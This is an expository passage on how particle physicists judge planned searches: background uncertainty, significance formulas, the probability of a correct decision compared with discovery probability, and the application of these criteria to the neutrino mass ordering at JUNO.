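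Cousins and colleagues recommend the exact test for general use with a control count, though it is too strict when counts are very small. Profiling is a close approximation that also extends to several backgrounds at once. None of these methods is reliable at five sigma if experimenters know only that the background estimate is accurate to, say, 20%. If the estimate is too low, the uncertainty calculated from it is also too small, when it needs to be large. Cousins and colleagues found serious errors of this kind for relative uncertainties above 10%. As a rule of thumb, they distrust any significance larger than one divided by the relative uncertainty, which is five sigma at 20%.

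Before there are data, planners need a formula that uses only expected counts. Many use

expected significance ≈ n_s / √(n_b + σ_b²),

which adds the variance of the background estimate to that of the count. Canonero and Cowan show that this follows from the profile method when the signal and σ_b² are both much smaller than the background. Without those assumptions the method gives

Z = √(2[(n_s + n_b) ln((n_s + n_b)(n_b + σ_b²) / (n_b² + (n_s + n_b)σ_b²)) − (n_b²/σ_b²) ln(1 + σ_b²n_s / (n_b(n_b + σ_b²)))]).

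Cowan had presented this formula at a conference in 2012, and physicists were using it long before the two published it. With n_b = 11, n_s = 10.61 and a background uncertainty of 25% (σ_b = 2.75), it gives 2.1 sigma, while the short formula gives 2.5.

To check the formulas, Canonero and Cowan simulated pairs of main and control counts for signals of 2, 5 and 10 events, with control samples half or twice the size of the main sample and relative uncertainties of 25% and 100%. Both formulas agree with the simulations when the background is large. When the background is small, the short formula can overestimate the significance, and the full formula is much closer, especially for the larger signals. A further correction improves the accuracy for counts of only a few events, except in some cases where the control sample is so large that the background is practically known. The simulations calculate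 each p-value at the profiled background, so they cannot reveal a flaw in the profile method itself.

The probability of a correct decision has an equally short formula. Suppose that the experimenters subtract the estimated background from the main count and report a signal when the difference exceeds a threshold. The variance of the difference is n_b + σ_b² without a signal and n_s + n_b + σ_b² with one. Applying the equal-tails argument from the square-root formula gives

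probability of a correct decision ≈ Φ(√(n_s + n_b + σ_b²) − √(n_b + σ_b²)).

The only change is the σ_b² term under each square root. In the example, the probability of a correct decision is 0.85 with a control sample as large as the main one, 0.89 with one four times as large, and 0.90 with one ten times as large. Enlarging the control sample further adds less than one percentage point, so the effort is better spent on the main sample.

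### How much more data can help

If the backgrounds are known exactly, the probability of a correct decision always approaches one as the experiment collects more data. Whether it still does when they are uncertain depends on the kind of uncertainty. The table gives results from the square-root formulas for the search with n_b = 11 and n_s = 10.61 as the amount of data grows.

| Amount of data | Range up to 50% above n_b | Range up to 100% above n_b | Bell curve, 50% of n_b at any size | Control sample that grows with the data |
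|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 4 times | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| 16 times | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.999 |
| 100 times | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

For a range, if δn_b is smaller than n_s, the highest background is still below the lowest signal plus background. With enough data, the fluctuations become small compared with that gap, and the worst-case value approaches one. If δn_b is at least n_s, a high background alone can produce the same counts as a low background plus the signal. No amount of data can then separate the two, and the worst-case value stays at one half. Signal and background grow at the same rate, so more data cannot change which case applies.

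If σ_b is always a fixed fraction f of the background, the criterion levels off at Φ(n_s/(2f·n_b)), because a bell curve has no upper bound and there is always some chance that the background is high enough to be mistaken for a signal. The expected significance also levels off, at n_s/(f·n_b). The control sample in the last column starts with the same 50% uncertainty, but it grows with the main sample, so the relative uncertainty falls as one over the square root of the amount of data and the limit disappears.

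Cranmer describes a Higgs search where this mattered, in the channel where the Higgs boson appears together with two top quarks and decays into two bottom quarks. The plans for ATLAS predicted 42 signal events and 219 background events, with an uncertainty of about 10% in the background. Cranmer judged that this uncertainty would probably keep the channel from ever reaching five sigma. The formula is consistent with this, since it limits the expected significance to 42/21.9, or 1.9 sigma, and the probability of a correct decision to 0.83. If the 10% were instead the upper end of a range, the extra background would be at most 22 events, fewer than the 42 from the signal, and more data would eventually settle the question. With a range of 25%, the extra background could reach 55 events, more than the signal, and more data would not help. Whether to keep running therefore depends on how a rough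 estimate of the background uncertainty is interpreted.

For planners, knowing whether an uncertainty shrinks with more data is therefore more important than knowing its exact size today. A control sample does not guarantee that it shrinks, because the formulas assume that τ is known, and experimenters often get τ from a simulation or from an assumed curve through the control region. Cranmer shows two plausible shapes for the background spectrum in the two-photon Higgs search. An error of 5% in τ causes an error of about 5% in the background, however many control events there are. A simulated sample that stays the same size while the real data grow similarly limits how far the uncertainty can shrink.

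### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

The range treatment can be criticised for assuming the least favourable background and, more seriously, for requiring someone to choose where the range ends. In the example, moving the end from 25% to 50% lowers the worst-case value from 0.83 to 0.72, and no measurement supports either choice. Charles, Descotes-Genon and colleagues (2016), in *Modelling theoretical uncertainties in phenomenological analyses for particle physics*, call the choice of range "important, but arbitrary". Physicists who fit many measurements at once have the same problem. *Revisiting the Global Electroweak Fit of the Standard Model and Beyond* (2008) also confines theoretical errors to fixed ranges, and warns that when a range is narrow, the best fit usually lies at its edge, so the result depends on the chosen range.

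Another objection is that a range is not a proper uncertainty. *Beyond Scale Variations* (2024) requires a theoretical uncertainty to reflect what is known, to have the right correlations and to allow some statistical interpretation. A range alone allows no statistical interpretation. The worst-case formula also gets the correlations wrong when it combines a high background for one hypothesis with a low background for the other, because the same missing correction applies to both. The paper proposes treating the missing terms of the calculation as nuisance parameters, so that theoretical uncertainties would be handled with the same methods as control measurements.

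Bityukov and Krasnikov would answer that a bell curve is just as arbitrary when nobody knows the distribution. The arbitrary choice is also harder to notice with a bell curve, because its width looks like a measurement. At five sigma, the result depends on the far tail of a curve that somebody picked for convenience.

At five sigma, taking the worst case over a range of two or two and a half standard deviations requires about as many events as the statistical treatment, so the worst case is not always the more pessimistic choice. On a background of 100 events, a discovery requires 167 events both for the worst case over a range of up to 10% and for a 5% uncertainty treated by profiling. It requires 186 events for a range of up to 25% and 185 for a control measurement with 10% uncertainty.

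A range wide enough for a discovery claim is too wide for the probability of a correct decision. In the example with 11 background events, a 25% bell-curve uncertainty gives a probability of 0.86. A range gives the same value if it ends at about 15%, or 0.6 standard deviations of the bell curve. The decision threshold here is only about one standard deviation from each mean, so extreme backgrounds matter much less than they do at five sigma. Charles and colleagues propose an adaptive range for their own tests, which widens with the significance under consideration, and the same idea would help here.

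Planners who have no basis for choosing a range can report the worst-case value for several values of δ, along with the ratio n_s/n_b, which is the δ at which the worst-case value reaches one half. This ratio does not depend on the choice of range. It is 0.96 in the example, so the background would have to be nearly double the estimate before the search became worthless. For the two-photon Higgs search at CMS, it is 0.12. If the experimenters had only a theoretical prediction of that background, and the prediction could be 13% too low, the worst-case value would be one half no matter how long the LHC ran.

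## Comparing the criterion with discovery probability and expected significance

The measures that planners usually quote can rank two searches differently from the probability of a correct decision. Suppose search A has an expected signal of 8 events on a background of 1, and search B has an expected signal of 50 on a background of 100. A could use a strict event selection and B a loose one.

### Signal over the square root of background

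The oldest measure, n_s/√n_b, is the expected excess divided by the typical fluctuation of the background. It is 8 for A and 5 for B. It assumes that the count follows a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when the background is small. Under that assumption, A's expected total of 9 events would be 8 sigma above the background, but a Poisson background with a mean of 1 produces 9 or more events about once in 890,000 runs, which corresponds to 4.7 sigma.

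Even with a large background, the ratio describes only a typical run. Bityukov and Krasnikov point out that a search with a ratio of five has a discovery probability of 50%, because half of all runs give a count below the expected one. They also calculated the error rates for searches with a ratio of exactly five. With 5 signal events on a background of 1, the false-alarm rate is 8.0% and the miss rate is 6.2%. Both rates approach 0.6% as the background grows, so the error rates of searches with the same ratio can differ by about a factor of ten.

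Punzi gives an example in which the ratio n_s/√n_b ranks the worse of two designs higher. The first design expects 0.1 signal events on a background of 0.00001, and the second expects 10 on a background of 1. The ratio is 32 for the first design and 10 for the second. Yet the first design would record no events in 90% of runs even if the signal existed. Its probability of a correct decision is 0.55, compared with 0.99 for the second. Physicists often choose their selection cuts by maximizing a figure of this kind, and maximizing n_s/√n_b can lead them to cuts so strict that almost no signal survives.

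*CMOS Image Sensors for CEvNS Detection at Nuclear Reactors* (2026), a plan to detect reactor neutrinos with camera-type chips, rejects the ratio because the expected counts are small.

The variant n_s/√(n_s + n_b) gives the opposite ranking, 2.7 for A and 4.1 for B. Punzi argues that this variant better reflects how precisely experimenters could measure a new process's rate after finding it than how likely they are to find it.

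### Median and Asimov significance

The expected significance is the median significance over the counts that the signal would produce. *Asymptotic formulae for likelihood-based tests of new physics* (Cowan, Cranmer and colleagues, 2010) uses the median instead of the mean because the conversion from p-values to sigmas is not linear. The median significance therefore corresponds to the median p-value, but the mean significance does not correspond to the mean p-value. The median count is 9 for A and 150 for B, which gives expected significances of 4.73 and 4.62 sigma.

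Searches with many bins need a large number of simulated experiments to find the median. Cowan and colleagues showed that a single artificial data set, in which every count equals its expected value, gives a good approximation. They called it the Asimov data set, after an Isaac Asimov story in which one representative voter replaces the whole electorate. For a single count with a known background, the result is

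Z = √(2[(n_s + n_b) ln(1 + n_s/n_b) − n_s]).

This gives 4.85 for A and 4.65 for B. Unlike n_s/√n_b, it ranks Punzi's two designs sensibly, giving 1.3 sigma for the design with 0.1 signal events and 5.7 sigma for the design with 10.

The approximation needs reasonably large counts. *Light Dark Matter Discovery Potential and Model Selection at LDMX* (2026) studies a planned search for dark matter with an electron beam. The search is expected to produce few events in each bin, so the paper simulates the experiments directly. Above five sigma, it uses the approximate formulas because simulating enough experiments would take too much computing.

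### Signals that must end in a verdict

Punzi objects that planners can infer little about the chance of a discovery from an average number of sigmas, and nothing about what the experiment could exclude if it found no signal. He proposes instead the sensitivity region, the set of signals for which the search must end in either a discovery or an exclusion.

Search A, for example, needs 10 events for a five-sigma discovery. If the signal averaged 14.7 events, the total would average 15.7, and the probability of counting 9 or fewer would be 5%. Any count below 10 would therefore exclude that signal at the usual 95% level, and any count of 10 or more would be a discovery. The same holds for every larger signal, so the sensitivity region of search A starts at 14.7 events. Search B needs 155 events for a discovery, and its region starts at a signal of 76.

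Both predicted signals, 8 and 50, are too small to guarantee a verdict. If A and B look for the same particle, planners can compare how common it would have to be for each search to guarantee one. It would have to be 1.84 times as common as predicted for A and 1.52 times for B. B therefore guarantees a verdict wherever A does, which makes it the better search by this measure. When neither search's region of guaranteed verdicts contains the other's, Punzi considers the choice a matter of strategy that statistics cannot settle.

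The region also helps planners choose cuts. If a is the number of sigmas required for a discovery, the best cuts approximately maximize the efficiency divided by (a/2 + √n_b). Planners can choose cuts this way without guessing the size of the signal, which they must do to use the probability of a correct decision. Punzi (2020), in *Sensitivity optimization of multichannel searches for new signals*, extends the method to searches that combine several counts and notes that a number of published searches have used the original version.

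### Ranking the two searches

| Measure | A (8 on 1) | B (50 on 100) | Better search |
|---|---|---|---|
| n_s/√n_b | 8.0 | 5.0 | A |
| n_s/√(n_s + n_b) | 2.7 | 4.1 | B |
| Median significance | 4.73 | 4.62 | A |
| Asimov formula | 4.85 | 4.65 | A |
| Discovery probability | 0.41 | 0.35 | A |
| Signal needed for a certain verdict, relative to the prediction | 1.84 | 1.52 | B |
| Probability of a correct decision | 0.980 | 0.988 | B |

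For the probability of a correct decision, experimenters report a signal at 4 events in A and at 124 in B. The false-alarm rate is 1.9% in A and 1.1% in B, and the miss rates are 2.1% and 1.3%. For a discovery, the thresholds are 10 and 155 events. (A threshold of 154 would raise B's discovery probability to 0.38, but its false-alarm rate of 3.3 in ten million is slightly above the five-sigma limit.)

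The discovery probability and the probability of a correct decision disagree because they apply different limits to false alarms. The next table gives the power of both searches as the limit becomes stricter.

| False-alarm limit | Power of A | Power of B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 sigma | 88% | 94% |
| 4 sigma | 68% | 73% |
| 4.5 sigma | 54% | 54% |
| 5 sigma | 41% | 35% |

Going from three sigma to five raises the threshold from 6 to 10 events in A and from 132 to 155 in B. If the signal exists, A's count typically fluctuates by 3 events and B's by 12. The increase is therefore 1.3 times the typical fluctuation in A and 1.9 times in B, so B loses more power. B is the better search at a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, but A is better at five sigma.

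Uncertainty in the background changes the comparison. If the true background could be up to 10% higher than predicted, this adds at most 0.1 events in A but up to 10 in B, a fifth of the signal. The probability of a correct decision, again taken in the worst case, falls slightly to 0.977 in A and much further to 0.961 in B, so A is now ahead. The order changes when the possible excess is between 4% and 5%. The discovery probability stays at 0.41 in A and drops to 0.09 in B.

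The ranking also depends on the assumed signal strength. B leads at the predicted strength, but if the signal were half as large, the probability of a correct decision would be 0.90 for A and 0.88 for B, even with perfectly known backgrounds.

### When more data lowers the expected significance

The median significance sometimes falls when an experiment improves, which a measure of quality should not do. Bhattiprolu, Martin and Wells (2020), in *Criteria for projected discovery and exclusion sensitivities of counting experiments*, found that the median significance follows a sawtooth pattern. This happens because the median count is a whole number, so it stays fixed while the expected counts change a little and then jumps by one.

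One of their examples has a signal of 6 events. With a background of 0.68, the median count is 7 and the median significance is 4.3 sigma. Reducing the background to 0.66 makes the experiment cleaner, but it lowers the median count to 6 and the median significance to 3.8 sigma.

More data can also lower the median significance. In another of their examples, the expected background is one event in a million runs. With 0.8 expected signal events, the median count is 1 and the median significance is 4.75 sigma. Doubling the data doubles the expected signal to 1.6 events and also doubles the background. The median count is still 1, but background alone is now twice as likely to produce an event, so the median significance falls to 4.61 sigma.

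Bhattiprolu and colleagues recommend the "exact Asimov significance". Planners put the mean count n_s + n_b into the exact Poisson formula for the p-value, which gamma functions extend to counts that are not whole numbers. In the example with 6 signal events, this gives about 4.2 sigma for both backgrounds, very slightly higher for the smaller one. The mean significance over all possible counts also varies smoothly with the background. So does the older Asimov formula, but it tends to be optimistic, giving values near the upper edge of the sawtooth.

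The exact version of the expected significance is infinite when there is no background, however small the expected signal. *Statistical significances and projections for proton decay experiments* (Bhattiprolu, Martin and Wells, 2022) suggests also requiring a minimum chance of seeing at least one event when the background is extremely small. A 95% chance, for instance, requires 3.0 expected signal events. The probability of a correct decision needs no such addition, because without background it equals 1 − e^(−n_s)/2, which rises smoothly from one half as the expected number of signal events, n_s, increases.

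Discovery probability also has a sawtooth, as Bhattiprolu and colleagues showed. With 10% more data, search A would have 1.10 expected background events and still need 10 events for a discovery, and its discovery probability would be 53%. With 12% more data, the expected background would be 1.12 events. The false-alarm rate at a threshold of 10 would then be just over the limit, so the threshold would have to rise to 11, and the discovery probability would fall to 43%.

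### Why the probability of a correct decision cannot fall

If experimenters know the background and use the best cut-off, collecting more data cannot lower the probability of a correct decision. The best cut-off on the full count has the lowest average error rate of all possible rules, including rules that ignore the additional data.

A similar argument applies to the background. Suppose better shielding reduces it from 0.68 to 0.66 events. The experimenters could use a random number generator to add invented events to their count, averaging 0.02 per run. The sum of two independent Poisson counts is also a Poisson count, so the total would have exactly the same distribution as the count with the old shielding. Because the cleaner experiment can be made to match the old one in this way, its best cut-off must perform at least as well as the best cut-off for the old one.

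A larger signal cannot make a search worse by this criterion either, because experimenters can turn a search with a large signal into one with a small signal and the same background. They discard events at random, which reduces the signal and the background in the same proportion, and then add invented events to restore the background to its original level.

Reducing the background from 0.68 to 0.66 events raises the probability of a correct decision from 0.965 to 0.966 but lowers the median significance. In search A, collecting 12% more data instead of 10% more raises the probability of a correct decision from 0.982 to 0.983 but lowers the discovery probability.

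By the same reasoning, a team with 12% more data could leave out the last part and keep its 53% discovery probability, so the drop is not a real loss. It happens because the false-alarm rate has a fixed limit and the threshold must be a whole number. The probability of a correct decision does not impose this limit. Its two error rates can still jump when the best cut-off moves, but their average does not, because the old and new cut-offs have the same average error rate at that point.

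These arguments are a special case of a general result about the trade-off curve, which gives the lowest possible miss rate for each false-alarm rate. *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions* (2026) states that one experiment can be turned into another by random processing of its results exactly when its trade-off curve is nowhere above the other's. This relation is called the Blackwell ordering. It does not order A and B, because B has more power at three sigma and A has more at five, so reasonable measures can rank them differently.

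The argument about background assumes that the signal stays the same. A cut that removes background usually removes some signal too, so the loss can be real. The LDMX study tested a cut on the electron's energy that reduced the background about tenfold. When only one background event was expected before the cut, the cut made the expected exclusion limit worse. It removed some of the signal and some of the information in the shape of the energy distribution, and left fewer events for estimating the size of the background.

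### The case against the criterion

For particle physicists, the main objection is still the false-alarm rate. At the best cut-off, search A would report a new particle based on 4 events, and would do so in 1.9% of runs without a signal, which is about 66,000 times the false-alarm rate allowed by the five-sigma limit. B's better score is a poor reason to build B if the goal is a discovery.

Another objection is that the criterion forces a verdict from every count. Demortier and Lyons (2014), in *Testing Hypotheses in Particle Physics*, describe the actual practice as two separate tests, one of background alone and one of signal plus background. At the usual standards, A and B would have these outcomes:

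| Outcome | A, signal exists | A, no signal | B, signal exists | B, no signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 41% | 0.00001% | 35% | 0.00002% |
| No verdict | 57% | 1.9% | 60% | 0.2% |
| Exclusion | 2.1% | 98.1% | 4.5% | 99.8% |

If the signal exists, both searches will most likely end without a verdict. Scores of 0.980 and 0.988 give no hint of this.

The two tests can also reject both hypotheses. Demortier and Lyons give an example with 10 expected background events, 100 expected events in total if the signal exists, and 30 observed. Background alone would produce 30 or more events only about once in four million runs, but 30 is also far too few for the predicted signal. Perhaps the signal is real but weaker than predicted, or the background estimate is wrong. The rule behind the probability of a correct decision has a cut-off of 39 events here, so the decision would be "no signal".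 The planned search would have scored almost exactly one, because the score assumes that one of the two hypotheses is true.

Exclusion on its own can mislead too, and here the criterion does better. Bhattiprolu and colleagues consider a search with an expected background of 8.4 events, an expected signal of 2.2, and 5 events observed. If the signal existed, the probability of seeing five or fewer events would be 4.75%, which is low enough to exclude it at 95%. But the count is low even for background alone, so it is weak evidence about the signal. Physicists often correct for this by dividing the 4.75% by the probability of five or fewer events without a signal, 16%, which gives 0.30, far above the 0.05 needed for exclusion. The probability of a correct decision for this search is 0.64, from which the planners could have seen beforehand that the search would barely distinguish the two hypotheses.

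The scores of good searches are also hard to tell apart. With 76 signal events instead of 50, search B would have a discovery probability of 95% instead of 35%, but its probability of a correct decision would rise only from 0.988 to 0.9995. The average error rate shows the difference better, falling from about one wrong decision in 82 to one in roughly 1,900. Ranking the searches by error rate gives the same order, so this is a problem of presentation, unlike the objection about false alarms.

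### What to report alongside it

A designer who quotes the probability of a correct decision should also give the two error rates and the cut-off. For searches that score above about 0.95, error frequencies such as "one wrong decision in 50" are easier to compare than probabilities such as 0.980.

The designer should also include the power at the false-alarm limit that the experimenters will apply. If they will follow the five-sigma convention, this power is the discovery probability, and it should count for more than the probability of a correct decision when the two lead to different choices. The designer should include the chance of ending without a verdict as well, because it affects whether a second run or another experiment will be necessary.

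If the size of the signal is uncertain, a single score is not enough. The designer can repeat the calculation for half the predicted signal and for the highest plausible background. Either change would reverse the ranking of A and B. Punzi's threshold is also useful because it does not depend on a predicted signal.

When the ranking of two designs depends on the false-alarm limit, it helps to state the limit at which the ranking reverses. For A and B, with known backgrounds and the predicted signals, it reverses at about 4.5 sigma, or three in a million. Whoever chooses between them can then decide whether the experiment needs a stricter limit than that, which is easier to judge than the difference between 0.980 and 0.988.

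## How the criterion was used for the neutrino mass ordering

The criterion suits the neutrino mass ordering much better than it suits searches for new particles, where it tolerates too many false alarms and assumes that one of two exact predictions is true. Two of the three neutrino masses are close together, and the third is either larger than both (the normal ordering) or smaller than both (the inverted ordering). Older papers use "hierarchy" instead of "ordering". In the standard theory exactly one of the two orderings is true, and neither wrong answer is clearly worse than the other. Adam, Ahola and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measurement of Neutrino Oscillation Parameters at JUNO* that the correction for looking in many places, which gave rise to the five-sigma convention, does not apply because there are only two possible answers.

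JUNO is a detector in southern China that records antineutrinos from nuclear reactors about 52 km away. Neutrinos change type as they travel, at rates set by the differences between their squared masses. These changes leave fine ripples in the energy spectrum at JUNO, and the mass ordering slightly shifts the ripples' positions.

### The difference in fit

For each ordering, physicists predict the number of events in every energy bin and adjust the other unknown quantities until the prediction fits the data as well as possible. They measure the remaining mismatch by χ², the sum over all bins of the squared discrepancy divided by its variance. The test statistic is the difference in fit,

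Δχ² = χ²(inverted) − χ²(normal),

so a positive value favours the normal ordering.

Suppose the normal ordering is true, and let dᵢ be the difference between the two predictions in bin i, in units of that bin's standard deviation. The data equal the normal prediction plus random noise gᵢ, drawn from a standard bell curve. Substituting this into the definition gives

Δχ² = Σ dᵢ² + 2 Σ dᵢgᵢ.

The first sum is a fixed number, M, which is the mean fit difference. The second term averages zero and has a standard deviation of 2√M. If the inverted ordering is true, the fit difference has a mean of −M and the same standard deviation.

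The two means are 2M apart, which is √M standard deviations. A median experiment therefore rejects the wrong ordering at Z = √M sigma, the expected significance. Experimenters who simply choose the better-fitting ordering are wrong when Δχ² has the wrong sign. Zero is halfway between the means, Z/2 standard deviations from each, so

probability of a correct decision = Φ(Z/2).

The two error rates are equal here, so averaging them loses no information. The square-root formula for counting searches has the same limit. When the background is large, √(n_s + n_b) − √n_b is close to n_s/(2√n_b), which is half the expected significance.

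The adjustable quantities can shrink M greatly. Ge, Hagiwara and colleagues (2012) found in *Determination of mass hierarchy with medium baseline reactor neutrino experiments* that a detector 30 km from a reactor could hardly distinguish the orderings even if it measured energies perfectly, because a small change in the assumed mass difference makes the wrong ordering fit the data. At around 50 km, such a change no longer makes the wrong ordering fit, provided the energy resolution is good enough. With a 5,000-tonne detector, improving one component of the resolution from 3% to 2% would cut the time needed to reach three sigma from 14 years to 5.

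### Three answers for the same experiment

Planners commonly took the square root of M as a number of sigmas, Z, and converted it to a confidence level, so M = 9 became three sigma, or 99.7%. Ciuffoli, Evslin and Zhang objected in *Sensitivity to the Neutrino Mass Hierarchy* (2013) that the theorem behind this conversion requires one hypothesis to be a special case of the other. They derived Φ(Z/2) as the "probability of success", which is 93.3% for M = 9. Qian, Tan and colleagues had already proposed this probability as one of several measures of a planned experiment in *Statistical Evaluation of Experimental Determinations of Neutrino Mass Hierarchy* (2012). Evslin's *Confidence in the neutrino mass hierarchy*, from late 2013, lists five studies that quoted it.

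Both proposals also considered a median experiment, in which Δχ² is exactly 9. With equal prior weights, the odds in favour of the better-fitting ordering are e^(Δχ²/2), here 90 to 1, so the probability that it is the true ordering is 98.9%.

The two percentages differ because experiments with the same design can give very different results. For M = 9, the standard deviation of Δχ² is 6. About one experiment in six gives a value below 3, where the probability of the normal ordering is at most 82%, and one in fifteen gives a negative value, which favours the wrong ordering. Unusually high values do not offset the low ones, because a value of 15 raises the probability only from 98.9% to 99.9%. Averaged over all experiments, the probability that the favoured ordering is right is 93.3%.

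Qian and colleagues also calculated a third figure, the average probability assigned to the true ordering, which is 90.1%. They suggested it for anyone who wants a single number. It is lower than 93.3% because the true ordering gets a probability below one half in the experiments that favor the wrong ordering.

| Mean fit difference | Expected significance | Probability of a correct decision | Probability that a median experiment's answer is right | Chance of rejecting the wrong ordering at three sigma |
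|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 93.3% | 98.9% | 59% |
| 16 | 4 | 97.7% | 99.97% | 89% |
| 25 | 5 | 99.4% | 99.9996% | 98.7% |

The last column uses the two-sided convention, as Blennow and colleagues do. For M = 9, three sigma then requires a fit difference of 7.7. Under the one-sided convention it requires 9, and the chance of reaching it falls to 50%. Qian and colleagues instead require a 99.87% probability that the ordering is right. This corresponds to a fit difference of 13.3, which only 24% of experiments would reach. Comparing promises of "three sigma" in two proposals therefore requires checking which definition each one uses.

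### The objection that it halves the sensitivity

*A comment on estimating sensitivity to neutrino mass hierarchy in neutrino experiments* (Vitells and Read, 2013) replied that the new measures made good experiments look poor. It mainly criticized the average posterior probability, the 90.1% figure above. One study had used that probability to conclude that a discovery would need a mean fit difference of about 100, an expected significance of ten sigma.

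With M = 100, the average probability left for the wrong ordering is about four in ten million, close to the five-sigma level. But 99% of such experiments would leave the wrong ordering a probability of a few in a trillion or less. A few very unlucky experiments account for nearly all of the average, so almost no experiment would get a result close to it. Averaging p-values has a similar effect. For Z = 3, the average p-value is 1.7%, but the median is 0.13%.

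Vitells and Read's objection to Φ(Z/2) is different. If planners convert this probability back into sigmas, they get Z/2, half the usual figure. An experiment with Z = 5 has an even chance of a five-sigma discovery, and most of its possible results lie between four and six sigma. One proposal for a long-baseline neutrino experiment had defined "five-sigma sensitivity" by the chance of choosing correctly, which requires Z = 10. Such an experiment would be practically certain to make a five-sigma discovery and would typically reach nine to eleven sigma. (Readers who check the paper will find the chance of choosing correctly printed as 1 − Φ(Z/2), which is the chance of choosing wrongly.)

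They are right about the average posterior. Their case against Φ(Z/2) is weaker, because it applies to the conversion to sigmas and not to the probability itself. An experiment with M = 9 would pick the wrong ordering about once in 15 tries. The conversion doesn't change how experiments rank either, because Φ(Z/2) rises with Z. Unlike in the counting searches A and B, the criterion and the expected significance rank experiments the same way, as long as the bell-curve approximation holds and both orderings give the same spread. The choice between them then affects only how large an experiment planners think they need.

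### Crossing sensitivity

Blennow and colleagues arrived at nearly the same quantity by testing each ordering separately. Some results would reject both orderings at a low confidence level, and some would reject neither at a high one. At a single level in between, which they call the crossing sensitivity, every possible result rejects exactly one ordering. The two error rates are equal at that level, so it corresponds to the equal-tailed test in Bityukov and Krasnikov's 2003 paper.

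The simulations covered 100,000 data sets for each ordering in a planned version of JUNO, with six years of data from reactors totalling 36 gigawatts. The crossing came at an error rate of 5.2%, or a probability of a correct decision of 0.948. With an energy resolution of 3.5% instead of 3% at 1 MeV, the error rate rose to 12%.

The next table compares this with two planned detectors for neutrinos produced in the atmosphere. PINGU would extend the IceCube detector at the South Pole, and INO would be a magnetized iron detector in India. The last column is calculated from the mean fit differences.

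| Plan | Mean fit difference, normal / inverted | Median sensitivity | Probability of a correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PINGU, 5 years | 12.5 / 12.0 | 3.6 to 3.7 sigma | 0.96 |
| JUNO, 6 years, 3% resolution | 10.1 / 11.1 | 3.4 to 3.5 sigma | 0.95 |
| JUNO, 6 years, 3.5% resolution | 5.4 / 5.9 | 2.5 to 2.7 sigma | 0.88 |
| INO, 10 years | 5.5 / 5.4 | 2.6 sigma | 0.88 |

PINGU's lead over JUNO depends on θ₂₃, an angle that describes how neutrino types mix. The table assumes 45 degrees. For angles from 35 to 55 degrees, PINGU's median sensitivity after three years would range from two sigma to five or six. JUNO's result hardly depends on such unknowns, so its score is much more reliable at the planning stage.

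The problem is bigger for accelerator experiments, which send a beam of neutrinos through the Earth. Their event counts depend strongly on the CP phase, an unknown quantity that makes neutrinos and antineutrinos behave differently. For NOvA, a US experiment with an 810 km baseline, the median sensitivity if the ordering is inverted ranges from about one sigma at a phase of −90 degrees to almost three at +90 degrees. Evslin notes that at some phases the mean fit difference for NOvA can drop to zero, which would give the decision a 50% chance of being correct.

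To reject an ordering, Blennow and colleagues require the data to rule it out for every possible value of the phase. They do not average over the phase, because that would require assuming how likely each value is. The crossing sensitivity therefore has a single value whatever the true phase, much like the worst-case value for an uncertain background. This value is conservative, but it does not reflect that an experiment like NOvA had up to a 60% chance of reaching three sigma if the unknowns were favourable. To compare all the facilities by date, Blennow and colleagues plot the median sensitivity and the chance of a three-sigma rejection, with bands for the unknown quantities, and do not rank the facilities by crossing sensitivity.

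Planners can also use the probability of success to estimate how much an outside measurement would help. In Evslin's simulations of six years of JUNO data, combining the data with a measurement of the large mass splitting accurate to 4% gave the right ordering 94.6% of the time. Improving that accuracy to 1% raised the figure to 98.5%, reducing wrong answers from about one in 19 to one in 67.

Evslin also simulated an error in JUNO's energy scale. For one detector site, this error moved the mean fit difference from 14.1 to 8.2 if the ordering is normal, and from −17.0 to −21.5 if it is inverted. Both shifts favour the inverted ordering, so the rates of wrong decisions under the two orderings are no longer equal. Splitting the detector into halves at different distances from the reactors would have removed most of this bias.

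### JUNO's first result on the ordering

Adam and colleagues published JUNO's first indication of the ordering in September 2026, from 207.2 live days of data. The reactor data do not favour either ordering. JUNO's spectrum alone fits several values of the mass splitting almost equally well. When the value from Daya Bay, an earlier reactor experiment, is added, the difference in fit between the two orderings is close to zero.

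The preference for the normal ordering appears only when the analysis includes measurements from accelerator experiments. Reactor and accelerator experiments measure slightly different combinations of the mass splittings. Physicists convert both to the same splitting, first assuming one ordering and then the other, and the results should agree only under the correct assumption. They agree better under the normal ordering, with a fit difference of 4.86. If the ordering were inverted, a difference at least this large would have a 2% probability (2.1 sigma) at the least favourable CP phase. A separate Bayesian analysis gives a Bayes factor of 10.18, so the data are about ten times as probable under the normal ordering as under the inverted ordering. With equal prior weights, the normal ordering is 91% probable.

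Machado and Pinheiro (2026), in *Where does the neutrino Mass Ordering preference come from?*, show how fragile the preference for one ordering is. Combined with the reactor data, NOvA favours the normal ordering, but T2K, a similar experiment in Japan, favours the inverted one. Their values for the splitting differ by 3.5%, which is compatible with chance but about as large as the effect that distinguishes the orderings. If NOvA had measured T2K's value, combining both experiments with the reactor data would reject the normal ordering at 1.7 sigma. More JUNO data would not raise the significance of this kind of comparison much above three sigma, because it would then be limited by the accelerator measurements, which depend on how well physicists can model neutrinos hitting atomic nuclei.

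According to the review *Neutrino Anomalies and Tensions* (2026), a joint analysis of T2K and NOvA slightly favours the inverted ordering, by a factor of 1.3, but adding a reactor measurement of the mass splitting gives a weak preference for the normal ordering. *Evidence for Normal Neutrino Ordering with Combined Atmospheric Neutrino Experiments* (2026) reports further support for the normal ordering. JUNO should reach three sigma on its own after six to seven years of data, according to *Determining Neutrino Mass Ordering with NOvA and Upcoming JUNO Measurements* (2026).

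### What one result can test

Even if the normal ordering turns out to be true, JUNO's result will be weak evidence of whether planners calculated its chance of success correctly. A correct answer is only about 1.2 times as likely from an experiment with a 95% chance of success as from one with an 80% chance, and a wrong answer is only 4 times as likely from the second as from the first. Checking such probabilities would require many experiments whose true answers later became known. No number of results could show that Φ(Z/2) is a better measure than Z, since planners calculate both from the same mean fit difference.

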